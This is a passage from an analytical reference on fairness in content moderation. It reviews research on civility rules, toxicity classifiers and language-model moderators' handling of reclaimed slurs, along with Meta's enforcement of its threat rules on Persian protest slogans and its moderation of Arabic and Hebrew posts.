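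The three versions could also help separate the effect of tone from that of topic. If a moderation system flags only the first, it is probably reacting to tone. If it flags the first and third but allows the second, a calm tone did not prevent the flag, and the system is probably reacting to the mention of race or to the accusation. A writer could then avoid deletion only by leaving out what happened.

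### The case for civility rules

The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun gives a strong defence of civility in *The Virtue of Civility* (2000). For Calhoun, being civil means showing other people that one respects, tolerates and takes account of them. Private respect is not enough, because other people can recognise respect only through shared conventions, such as letting someone finish speaking or not swearing at them. When opponents follow these conventions, each has some assurance that the other still thinks them worth talking to, and they can go on disagreeing.

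Calhoun accepts that a society's conventions may be unjust, so that what counts as civil differs from what respect would require. She also holds that people do not owe a civil response to views their society has firmly agreed are intolerable, but that someone's personal certainty that a view is contemptible does not release them from the duty to be civil. If it did, civility would disappear from the disagreements where people need it most.

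Teresa Bejan, a political theorist, defends a less demanding kind of civility in *Mere Civility* (2017). Bejan's model is Roger Williams, the seventeenth-century founder of Rhode Island, who thought most of his neighbours' religions were damnable, told them so, and still insisted on living and talking with them. Mere civility requires people to keep talking to each other but allows open contempt for each other's beliefs. It depends on both sides being fairly hard to offend. Bejan also warns that people often call for civility to silence dissenters.

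Bejan's argument therefore supports a much narrower rule than most platforms have. Nextdoor, for example, forbids users to belittle other people's views, and Williams did that constantly. Calhoun's argument fits Nextdoor's rule better, but it depends on shared conventions, which neighbours with different dialects or backgrounds may not have.

Another defence of civility rules is that they protect people whom abuse would silence. Some evidence suggests that the groups most exposed to abuse want more moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026; not the Lee who wrote the dissertation) analysed 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. It compared judgements of the same comments and adjusted for age, education and politics. The estimated probability of asking for a comment's removal was 33% for women and 30% for men. It was 39% for Asian, 35%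 for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Women and Asian respondents were more likely to want comments removed even though they did not see more toxicity in them than others did.

Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these respondents, with one randomly chosen member deciding on each comment. They measured the share of the toxicity perceived by each group that the teams removed. Teams that were 10% men removed 22.5% of the toxicity that women perceived, while teams that were 90% men removed 12%. With moderators who matched the American population, and with three other realistic mixtures, teams removed between 10.6% and 13.5% of the toxicity that Black users perceived, the lowest share for any racial group.

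These results count against the idea that civility rules mainly serve comfortable majorities. But the differences in demand are only a few percentage points, and the study did not ask specifically about posts describing racism. A Black user could want moderators to delete more racist abuse but fewer complaints about it. The measure of protection also counts only the benefits of removal. A team that deleted every comment would get a perfect score, and if white users found an angry post about racism toxic, deleting it would count as protecting them.

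In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment that tested more directly what happens when toxic posts disappear. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. After two weeks of observation, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group, who were not told when this started. For six weeks it hid everything that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.3, which was 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would have seen. The average toxicity of what they saw was 73% lower than in the control group.

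When the extension hid toxic posts, users spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 9%, and a combined index of engagement across the three platforms also fell slightly. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, where the extension did not hide anything. If toxic posts drove people away, hiding them should have increased the time people stayed. The subjects of the posts they saw hardly changed, so the loss of political content, for example, is unlikely to explain the result.

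The result counts against the claim that civility rules keep people in a discussion, but does not refute it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited mostly through advertisements on Twitter, so their sample left out people whom abuse had already driven off social media. The figures are also averages over all users, most of whom presumably read insults aimed at others. Targets of daily abuse might have reacted very differently.

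Engagement is a poor measure of whether people are better off, because they may click on a quarrel and still wish they had not seen it. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity.

The field experiment also produced a result that favours civility rules. Users who saw fewer toxic posts became less toxic themselves, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. Rudeness seems to spread, so a rule that removes one insult may prevent others and so benefit people who would never have seen the original post. But because the extension used Detoxify with a threshold as low as 0.3, it probably hid some harmless swearing and justified anger along with the abuse. The experiment did not measure how much a platform-wide filter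 of this kind would harm the people whose posts it hid.

### Policing intolerance and leaving rudeness alone

Some researchers want moderation to protect people without requiring good manners. In *Beyond Incivility* (2022), a study of political comments on Facebook and news sites in Brazil, the communication scholar Patrícia Rossini separates incivility from intolerance, meaning attacks on people's rights or equal standing. She found that rude comments often came with reasons and with real engagement between people who disagreed. Intolerance was more common in discussions among people who already agreed, especially discussions about minorities. On this view, a toxicity score combines rudeness, which often accompanies healthy argument, with intolerance, which threatens it.

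The survey experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gives this distinction some support. Some people saw a post that was hateful but not profane, and others saw one that was profane but not hateful. There were signs that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one than to read similar neutral posts, which suggests that the hateful post made them worse off. The profane post had no such effect, and people found it more entertaining than a similar post without the swearing.

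Politeness can also conceal hostility. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, advises platforms to give profanity less weight because white supremacists use little of it in their online conversations. A milder example is a neighbour replying to a post about racism with "I'm sure they were only being friendly". Sanchez, Harrington and colleagues (2024) found in *Observers of social media discussions about racial discrimination condemn denial* that onlookers disapproved of people who denied that discrimination had occurred, but also adopted the denial themselves. A civility rule permits a reply like the neighbour's but may require deleting an angry answer to it. A rule against intolerance would probably permit the neighbour's reply too, since doubting one person's account is not an attack on a group's equal standing.

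Oh (2025) takes the proposal further in *From civility to parity*, arguing that automated moderation reproduces "white, middle-class norms of civility" while being presented as neutral. Oh wants it to pursue participatory parity instead, the philosopher Nancy Fraser's term for everyone being able to take part in social life as an equal. A moderator with this aim would ask whether a post makes it harder for someone to take part as an equal. It would leave up the angry post about the front door and remove a courteous proposal to keep Black families out of the building.

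Oh also wants moderation to consider who is speaking and in what context, and to replace purely numerical evaluation with standards that reflect justice and the views of the communities affected. Both ideas have drawbacks. Software that considers the speaker's identity has to know or guess it, which threatens privacy and encourages people to lie about it. A toxicity classifier's overall accuracy can hide injustice, but Lee's team also used counts to show that posts about racism are flagged too often, so Oh's objection to numbers is strongest against relying on a single average.

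The main objection to such proposals is that intolerance is harder to recognise than rudeness. Software can detect most swearwords with a word list, but detecting an argument that denies people's equality requires interpreting its meaning. The Annenberg School for Communication describes a test of seven AI systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems were inconsistent about what they classed as hate speech, especially in sentences about some groups. Newer models may do better, but if a platform replaced its civility rule with a ban on intolerance, its decisions would still depend heavily on which model it chose.

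Some of the clues that reveal polite hatred also appear in complaints about it. For example, ADL suggests looking for plural nouns and references to whiteness. People describing racism also write about "white people" and "white neighbours", so software that relied on these clues could flag the posts that the change was meant to protect.

People also disagree more about what is intolerant than about what is rude. Most people can agree that a swearword is rude, even if they disagree about whether it matters. But whether it is intolerant to oppose immigration, or to say that trans women should not compete in women's sport, is part of the political dispute. A platform that answers such questions will remove more speech from one side. This effect follows directly from what a rule against intolerance forbids, whereas a civility rule affects viewpoints indirectly.

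This reply is weaker for the most extreme posts. When Facebook surveyed its users, white conservatives largely agreed with other people about which hateful posts were worst. Calhoun's limit on civility suggests a similar approach, banning only the kinds of intolerance that people across a platform's political divisions already reject. Such a rule would miss much polite prejudice, but it would give the platform less power to settle unresolved disputes.

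But allowing all rudeness would go too far. If a neighbour replies to all the woman's posts by calling her an idiot and a liar, she may stop posting, even if he never mentions her race or questions anyone's equality. A rule against repeatedly insulting one person would prohibit his replies but allow her complaint about her front door.

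## Reclaimed slurs and moderation by language models

Reclaimed slurs are difficult for civility rules because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and hateful from another. Older toxicity classifiers were bad at telling these uses apart. Perspective is closing, so more platforms may turn to language-model moderators, which can follow a written exception for reclaimed slurs. Early tests of these models are discouraging, but they also show that members of the targeted groups often disagree about what counts as reclaimed.

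### Drag queens and white nationalists on Twitter

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists' accounts.

Queer linguists use the term "mock impoliteness" for the friendly insults that LGBTQ people trade to help one another cope with hostility. When Dias Oliva and colleagues read the tweets, they found that Perspective had missed the different meanings that offensive words can have in LGBTQ speech.

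The comparison does not prove that Perspective misapplied its definition, because Perspective measured rudeness and white nationalists can be polite. If a drag queen's joking insult would make a stranger leave the discussion, the high score was arguably correct, and the harm to drag queens was an unequal burden rather than the result of an error. The score was wrong if the insult amused everyone likely to read it. Either way, a platform that used toxicity scores to find hateful accounts would have looked at some of the drag queens before white nationalists.

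### How far members of a group agree

Members of the targeted group seem the obvious people to judge which uses of a slur are reclaimed. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to label 300 posts from Twitter and existing hate speech datasets. Six Black annotators labelled 100 posts containing the n-word, six LGBTQ annotators labelled 100 containing the f-word (a slur for gay men), and nine women labelled 100 containing the b-word (a slur for women).

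The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is how often two annotators give different answers about the same post. Expected disagreement is how often two answers would differ if they came from randomly chosen posts. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Researchers consider 0.8 high. If two annotators differ on 45% of posts and random pairs of answers differ 50% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.45/0.50 = 0.1, although the annotators agree on 55% of posts.

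The overall alphas were 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word. They varied by question:

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the slur reclaimed, supposing the author belongs to the group? | 0.10 | 0.21 | −0.03 |
| Is the slur derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Should a moderation model report the post, supposing the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
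| Should it report the post, supposing the author does not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

For each slur, all the annotators gave the same answer to the first question on only 11% to 13% of posts.

Some of this disagreement came from missing context. One reader took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other differences were personal, as with a trans interviewee who did not use the f-word because it seemed to belong to cisgender gay men. An interviewee who had labelled n-word posts said the form ending in "-er" is more often malicious than the form ending in "-a".

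Chance and colleagues recruited the annotators through networks for Black, queer and women researchers in AI and gave them no training. They did not aim for a representative sample, so other members of these groups might agree more or less than the annotators did.

Low agreement limits what a test of moderators can show, because researchers usually turn the answers into one correct label by majority vote. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, estimates how closely the average answers of one panel would match those of a second, similar panel. With *k* annotators, and treating alpha as the typical correlation between two of them, the expected correlation between the panels is:

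R = *k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α)

This gives about 0.7 for the nine women who labelled whether uses of the b-word were reclaimed, and 0.4 for the six people who did the same for the f-word. Alpha for the n-word was slightly negative, so it gives no reason to expect any match. A claim that a moderator misjudged a particular b-word post therefore has some support, but six different annotators could easily reverse the same claim about an n-word post.

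Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's "identity attack" score for each post with the share of annotators who wanted the post reported. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators thought the author was Black, but only 0.14 when they thought otherwise. Perspective gave no n-word post a score below 0.40, in effect scoring every use of the word as if it came from an outsider.

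For the f-word, the average difference was about 0.3 under both assumptions, so knowing the author's identity would not have brought Perspective much closer to the annotators. Some of its mistakes with this word did not involve reclamation. For example, it gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the author used the British slang word for them.

### Eight language models on the same posts

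In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang used these 300 posts to test eight language-model systems. Four were general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other four were built for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. They used Perspective as a baseline. The correct label for each post was the annotators' majority vote on whether the slur was reclaimed, and 59% counted as reclaimed.

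Chance and Chang measured each system's agreement with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the two labels match, and *p*ₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Suppose a system labels 40% of the posts as reclaimed. The two labels would then match by chance on about 48% of posts (0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.60). If they actually match on 55%, kappa is about 0.13.

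Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. The systems built for moderation were not consistently better than the general-purpose ones, and Perspective was near the bottom. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the best reached 0.04.

Chance and Chang see the n-word result as a sign that these systems serve Black users worst. That may be true, but unreliable labels could produce the same pattern. The systems did best on the slur whose annotators agreed most and worst on the one whose annotators agreed least. When annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, even an excellent moderator will probably have a kappa near zero. With only 100 posts per slur, a kappa near zero is also uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction, so the small negative values mean little. Chance and Chang acknowledge that the labels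 reflect a majority rather than a consensus.

The systems' flagging rates are stronger evidence. WildGuard flagged every post that the majority considered reclaimed and nearly all the others. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged n-word and f-word posts at high rates, even when the majority considered them reclaimed. These results depend much less on the labels, because a system that flags almost every use of a slur must be flagging some that members of the group find acceptable.

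However, WildGuard's makers designed it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots. Chance and Chang gave it ordinary social media posts and counted "harmful request" as a verdict that the slur was derogatory. They also converted the outputs of LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and Perspective into such verdicts, without asking any of these systems about reclamation. The results are a reason for caution among platforms that want to reuse these systems on posts, but they do not show that the systems fail at their intended jobs.

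The systems' written policies do not always settle whether flagging a reclaimed slur is an error in applying the policy or a burden the policy itself imposes. LlamaGuard 3's policy prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people because of characteristics such as race, so flagging an affectionate use is an error under that policy. ShieldGemma's policy lists racial slurs as violations but permits positive references to protected groups, so it is unclear whether reclaimed slurs are allowed. WildGuard's documentation does not define its hate speech category, and its verdicts do not include the category of the flagged text, so users cannot tell which rule it applied.

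All eight systems are well behind the best models of late 2026, and several are small. Malik and colleagues found larger models less affected by cues about a speaker's ethnicity, so newer models might also handle reclaimed slurs better. But testing them on the same majority labels would not reveal much improvement on the n-word. To measure any improvement, researchers would first need posts with more context, or annotators who agree more.

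### What a definition in the prompt changes

Chance and Chang tried to stop ShieldGemma, a language-model moderator, from flagging reclaimed slurs by adding a statement to its written policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. They counted text as flagged when the model gave a probability of a violation above 0.5.

The system's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. F1 combines two measures:

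F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here, recall is the share of reclaimed posts that the system left unflagged, and precision is the share of unflagged posts that were reclaimed.

F1 rose mostly because ShieldGemma flagged fewer posts of both kinds. On average, the new sentence lowered the probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 would then score 0.47, and a derogatory post that had scored 0.55 would score 0.49, so the system would flag neither. Because most of the posts were reclaimed and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, even an indiscriminate reduction in flags would raise F1.

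A moderator that never flagged anything would have had a still higher F1 of 0.74, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.59. F1 is misleading for these posts because it does not count slurs correctly flagged as attacks.

The average reduction was larger for reclaimed posts, but the results for individual slurs give little evidence that ShieldGemma had learned to distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. For the n-word, the reductions were nearly equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the reduction was larger for derogatory posts (0.05 against 0.02). Raising the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.6 would probably have had much the same effect as rewriting the policy.

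The general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation received a longer prompt that defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory". F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Even with the definitions, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were right more often than a system that labeled every post as reclaimed.

The definitions may not have caused these gains, because the longer prompt also told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the slur. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the original prompt did not mention it, so the models and the annotators were answering different questions in the first test. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to add the assumption and the definitions one at a time.

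The definitions changed how the models explained their verdicts. With the longer prompt, "reclamatory", a word from the prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why an n-word post was derogatory. Words from the definition of "reclaimed" appeared in explanations for both verdicts. A platform that sent users such explanations would repeat its rule without showing how it applied to their posts.

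Chance and Chang could not adjust LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard in this way because, in their tests, neither system took its policy from the prompt. A platform that noticed either system's mistakes could not correct them by rewording the rule.

Another approach is to give the model examples that members of a community have explained. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with 22 members of Bangladesh's Hindu and Chakma minorities to collect 132 examples of insensitive speech, each with an explanation of why it was hurtful. When GPT-4 comments on a new text, their system supplies it with relevant examples. They report that this made the feedback more accurate about the context.

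The evaluation was small, with two experts checking facts and 15 people judging usefulness, and it did not cover slurs. But explained examples could give a model information that a definition leaves out, such as the difference between the two endings of the n-word. The platform would still have to choose whose explanations to use when members of the group disagree.

### Commercial moderation services

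Many websites send their users' posts to a commercial moderation service instead of running their own model. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services in 2024 with about five million queries. The services showed opposite weaknesses on two of the four datasets, HateXplain and ToxiGen. HateXplain contains short posts, many with slurs and other explicit language. ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written statements that imply prejudice.

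| Service | HateXplain: acceptable posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: acceptable texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's last figure is doubtful. The audit also gives its accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, since half the texts were hateful.)

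The services flagged a large share of acceptable posts that used crude language and missed much of the hatred expressed without it. Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much individual words contributed to the services' mistakes. Two spellings of the n-word were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on HateXplain, and "gay" was among the top five for Google, Microsoft and Perspective. The researchers conclude that the services over-moderate reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which people answer hatred and may repeat its words.

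On ToxiGen, Perspective usually ranked hateful texts above acceptable ones (AUC 0.83), but it missed three quarters of the hateful texts because they scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more hateful texts but would also flag more acceptable posts like those in HateXplain.

An ordinary website would probably have fewer false positives than the table suggests, because HateXplain contains an unusual amount of hostile language. Of the posts that Hartmann and colleagues selected for containing neutral terms for minorities, 85% were labelled hateful. The false positive rates also cover every kind of acceptable post, so they do not show how often the services flagged reclaimed slurs.

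Websites that choose different moderation services will also enforce the same rule differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025), mentioned earlier, tested seven AI systems on artificial sentences. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group's name and a hostile phrase, and most also incited hostility or harm. Every group appeared in the same sentences, so differences in wording could not explain the results. Average scores for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", OpenAI's moderation service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94.

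Those gaps do not show how many decisions would differ, because the systems' scores are not on a common scale and each website can choose its own threshold. Fasching and Lelkes also call a system inconsistent when its scores vary widely, but a good system might well score these sentences differently, since they ranged from insults to calls for violence. Mistral's service looked very consistent because it gave almost every hateful sentence a score close to 1.

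The test also included slurs in positive sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slur as harmful anyway, while the other systems seemed to give more weight to the positive message. It is hard to say which was right, because the sentence might be affectionate from a member of the group but is still insulting from an outsider, and the text does not identify the writer.

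### Whether a moderator should know who is speaking

A platform could allow people to use a slur only if they belong to the group it targets. Both people whom Chance and colleagues interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it. Such a rule would abandon process neutrality, since the platform could treat two users differently for posting the same words. It would also require the platform to know each user's race, sexual orientation or gender.

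The platform could ask users whether they belong to the group, but many have good reason to keep this private. A data leak or a government demand could expose gay users in places where they face prosecution. Some people would lie, especially those who wanted to use slurs as insults without losing their accounts. Checking users' answers would mean collecting even more sensitive evidence. Membership is also not always clear, as the trans interviewee's view of the f-word shows.

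Software could instead guess a user's identity from their profile and posts. MultiPRIDE, a research competition held in Italy in February 2026, tested methods for detecting reclaimed LGBTQ slurs in English, Spanish and Italian tweets. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), a paper on one of the entries, explains that models trained mainly on outsiders' uses of slurs may overlook reclaimed uses.

Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained one model to look for signs that an author was LGBTQ and combined it with another that detected hate speech. On the Italian and Spanish tweets, the combination was not significantly better than a strong standard classifier. This is only weak evidence that identity does not help, because a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) notes that the competition had limited data with few reclaimed uses,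 and that people reclaim slurs differently across languages and cultures.

Software that guesses whether users belong to a group can exempt the wrong people from a ban on the group's slur, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 users are members, and that the software correctly identifies 80% of members and 90% of non-members. It will exempt 40 members and 95 non-members. The other ten members will remain subject to the ban, and will have to prove their membership if they appeal. Non-members would make up a smaller share of those exempted if most people who used the slur were members, but the platform would still have a list of its users' probable race or sexuality. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting users' identities for moderation because it supports surveillance.

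Information about identity can also distort judgements where it should be irrelevant. Malik and colleagues rewrote sentences in different dialects and also tested the effect of explicit markers of a speaker's ethnicity. The share of verdicts that changed with these markers varied between ethnicities. A model told that a writer is Black may therefore be more tolerant of a reclaimed slur but judge the writer's other posts less fairly.

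Chance and Chang suggest letting software decide only cases in which the meaning does not depend on the speaker, and sending the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers can consider the conversation and ask for advice, but they are expensive and may have no more information about the speaker than the software has. Members of the group a slur targets would also disagree with one another, so the outcome of an appeal might depend on who reviewed it.

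Platforms could also let readers set their own filters instead of making one decision for everyone. But if many readers hid all posts containing the n-word, Black users who had reclaimed it would lose much of their audience without breaking any rule.

A less intrusive rule would consider whom the slur is aimed at. In the annotators' answers, whether writers aimed a slur at themselves was among the more useful clues to whether a post should be reported. A platform could allow anyone to use a slur about themselves and forbid anyone to use one against somebody else. The rule would be formally neutral and require no identity data. It would protect "I'm a big black b*tch and I love it!", a post in the study to which Perspective gave a high score. An impostor could exploit the rule only by applying the slur to himself.

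The rule would still forbid friends from greeting each other with a reclaimed slur, which is one of the main uses of such words. A platform could allow this use by letting a community's moderators permit the word in their own space. Members who know one another can judge a joke and recognise an impostor better than a general moderation system can. If someone reposts the joke elsewhere, the platform's ordinary rule will apply again.

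## Protest slogans and Arabic posts under Meta's rules on threats

Like a reclaimed slur, a protest slogan can mean something different from its literal words. Rules against threats apply to every viewpoint, but a government's opponents are much more likely than its supporters to use violent-sounding slogans about its leaders. Enforcement can also favour one side when the two speak different languages and the software works better in one of them. Both problems have arisen on Meta's platforms.

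### "Death to Khamenei"

In July 2022, a Facebook user criticised Iran's compulsory hijab laws in a public group. The post included a cartoon in which the beard of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's Supreme Leader, formed a fist around a chained and blindfolded woman. The caption used the Persian phrase "marg bar" about both the government and Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters also use it to mean "down with", and had used it about Khamenei since at least 2017.

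Another user reported the post as hate speech. A human moderator removed it as a threat, and Facebook barred the writer from creating any content for seven days and from posting in groups for 30 days. The writer appealed, but Meta's software closed the appeal without a review.

The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* decision of January 2023 found that the moderator had followed instructions. In its public rule, Meta banned threats that could lead to death and said that language and context mattered. Its internal guidance allowed "death to" statements about most people, on the grounds that the word "death" does not name a method of violence. But moderators had to remove the phrase, whatever the context, if its target was in a "high-risk" category. The list of these categories was confidential and included heads of state, election candidates, activists and journalists.

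The list protected some government critics as well as government leaders. It still disadvantaged opponents of the regime in Iran, where the slogan was a standard form of protest. The removal was a mistake under the public rule but correct under the internal guidance, which therefore placed an unequal burden on protesters.

After the Oversight Board took the case, Meta accepted that the writer had not meant to call for violence. It restored the post in August as a "newsworthy" exception. By then, the penalties had expired and a government hijab day that critics used for protests had passed. The Board overturned the original removal and held that the post needed no exception, because in context the slogan was political rhetoric and not a credible threat.

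The Board also criticised how rarely Meta made such exceptions: it made only 68 worldwide in the year to June 2022. Meta had temporarily allowed everyone to use the slogan three times in 2019 and 2021, but not in 2022. In September 2022 it did allow Iranians to write "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered a more direct threat than the slogan.

Well-known users may also have had an advantage if their posts went to Meta's internal teams. From May 2022, those teams could remove the slogan without imposing the penalties that this writer received, but ordinary moderators could not.

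On 23 January 2023, Meta began allowing the slogan in the context of the Iranian protests. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, last updated in June 2023, adds that the company had begun reversing earlier penalties. Meta agreed to carry out two of the Board's seven recommendations fully and three partly, and was still assessing the other two. One of the partial measures was software that ranks appeals and automatically restores posts it classifies with high confidence as wrongly removed.

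The Board later counted posts containing the slogan before and after its decision. It found about 30% more posts after the decision on Instagram and no significant change on Facebook, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*. The Instagram increase is unlikely to be chance, but a change in the protests could have caused it instead of the decision. Comparing the slogan with one that Meta had allowed all along would have helped separate the two explanations.

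Nobody has published how much more often Meta wrongly removed Persian posts than English ones. The Board asked Meta how accurately it enforced the rule on threats in Persian, and how often software closed appeals in Persian compared with English, but Meta answered only in part. The decision therefore explains how the rule silenced one protester but doesn't show how many others it affected.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

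A review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine compared its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew more directly. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to 11 days of fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated the two languages without bias. Meta commissioned one from the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published its findings in September 2022.

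BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and that its software had proactively detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic. Meta more often failed to remove content that broke its rules when it was in Hebrew. But Meta also missed some incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

A major cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the fighting. An invented example shows how a classifier in only one language can produce both kinds of inequality. Suppose speakers of each language write 100,000 acceptable posts and 1,000 that incite violence. In each language, moderators acting on user reports remove 200 of the inciting posts and, by mistake, 50 acceptable ones. The Arabic-only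 classifier then removes another 400 inciting posts and 450 acceptable ones.

| | Acceptable posts wrongly removed | Inciting posts left online |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 500 | 400 |
| Hebrew | 50 | 800 |

An equally inaccurate Hebrew classifier would make the two rows identical but would not restore any Arabic posts. It would remove more of Hebrew speakers' acceptable posts, although it would also better protect people targeted by incitement in Hebrew.

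The Arabic classifier probably also made more mistakes with Palestinian Arabic than with other dialects. BSR says this is because the dialect is less common and the classifier learned from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. Classifiers trained on outsiders' ratings of African American English have a similar problem. Hebrew is more standardised, and its reviewers were much more likely to know the language and the local context.

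Some of the inequality came from the rules rather than from errors. Meta banned praise of organisations it classed as dangerous, partly because of American law on support for terrorist groups. The American lists of such groups focus disproportionately on Muslim organisations, and they included Hamas. Meta made no exception for what listed groups do as governments, so someone in Gaza could break the rule by praising the local authorities, while an Israeli could not break it by praising Israel's government. The penalties for breaking this rule were also unusually severe.

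The same lists also led a contractor to block the hashtag #AlAqsa by mistake. The contractor had copied terms from an American government list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The block hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results during clashes there.

### Whether the bias was intended

BSR found several instances of unintentional bias, which it defines as neutral policies and processes affecting some people differently. This is close to what this reference calls disparate impact. BSR found no evidence of intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats people differently.

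The distinction matters for blame but does little for a Palestinian journalist whose account is restricted. It also becomes less clear once a company knows about a problem, because leaving a known fault in place is a choice about priorities, even if the company doesn't want the fault. *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that Facebook already knew it was wrongly enforcing its counter-terrorism rules in Arabic, based on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked that year. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), rights groups welcomed the review but accused Meta of "constant and deliberate actions" to censor Palestinians.

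The review may be right that Arabic speakers lost more acceptable posts, but it has a serious weakness because it does not show how much of the difference came from inaccurate moderation. BSR published no error rates, because Meta's data did not meet the standard for detailed disclosure, and BSR had no figures for how often people broke the rules in each language. It also compared wrongful removals per user rather than per post. If Arabic speakers posted twice as much about the fighting, they would have had twice as many posts wrongly removed per user even if the software had been equally accurate in both languages.

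### What Meta did about the review

In its initial response, Meta (2022) accepted ten of the 21 recommendations fully and four partly, promised to assess six and rejected one. It said it did not necessarily agree with any of the findings. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In 2024, it narrowed the ban on praising dangerous organisations to "glorification" and allowed more political discussion of them, including about elections and human rights (Meta, 2024). That November, it began sending Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand their dialect.

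In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented, but some of these were only to conduct a review or an assessment. For example, BSR recommended assessing whether to build a classifier for particular Arabic dialects, and Meta (2023) marked this complete after deciding to build software that recognises a post's dialect. This software can help route a post to the right moderator, but it does not make the classifier that flagged the post more accurate.

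Meta dropped a recommendation to track how much hate speech targets each group, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without such figures, neither Meta nor outsiders can easily tell whether its software protects Jews, Muslims and other groups equally well. ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a joint letter from civil society organisations, had already called Meta's response to the review insufficient.

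### How many Arabic removals were mistakes

A leaked statistic seems to supply the missing error rate, but two accounts differ on whether people or software made the mistakes. The Associated Press story reports that human moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), part of EFF's series, attributes what appears to be the same finding to Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

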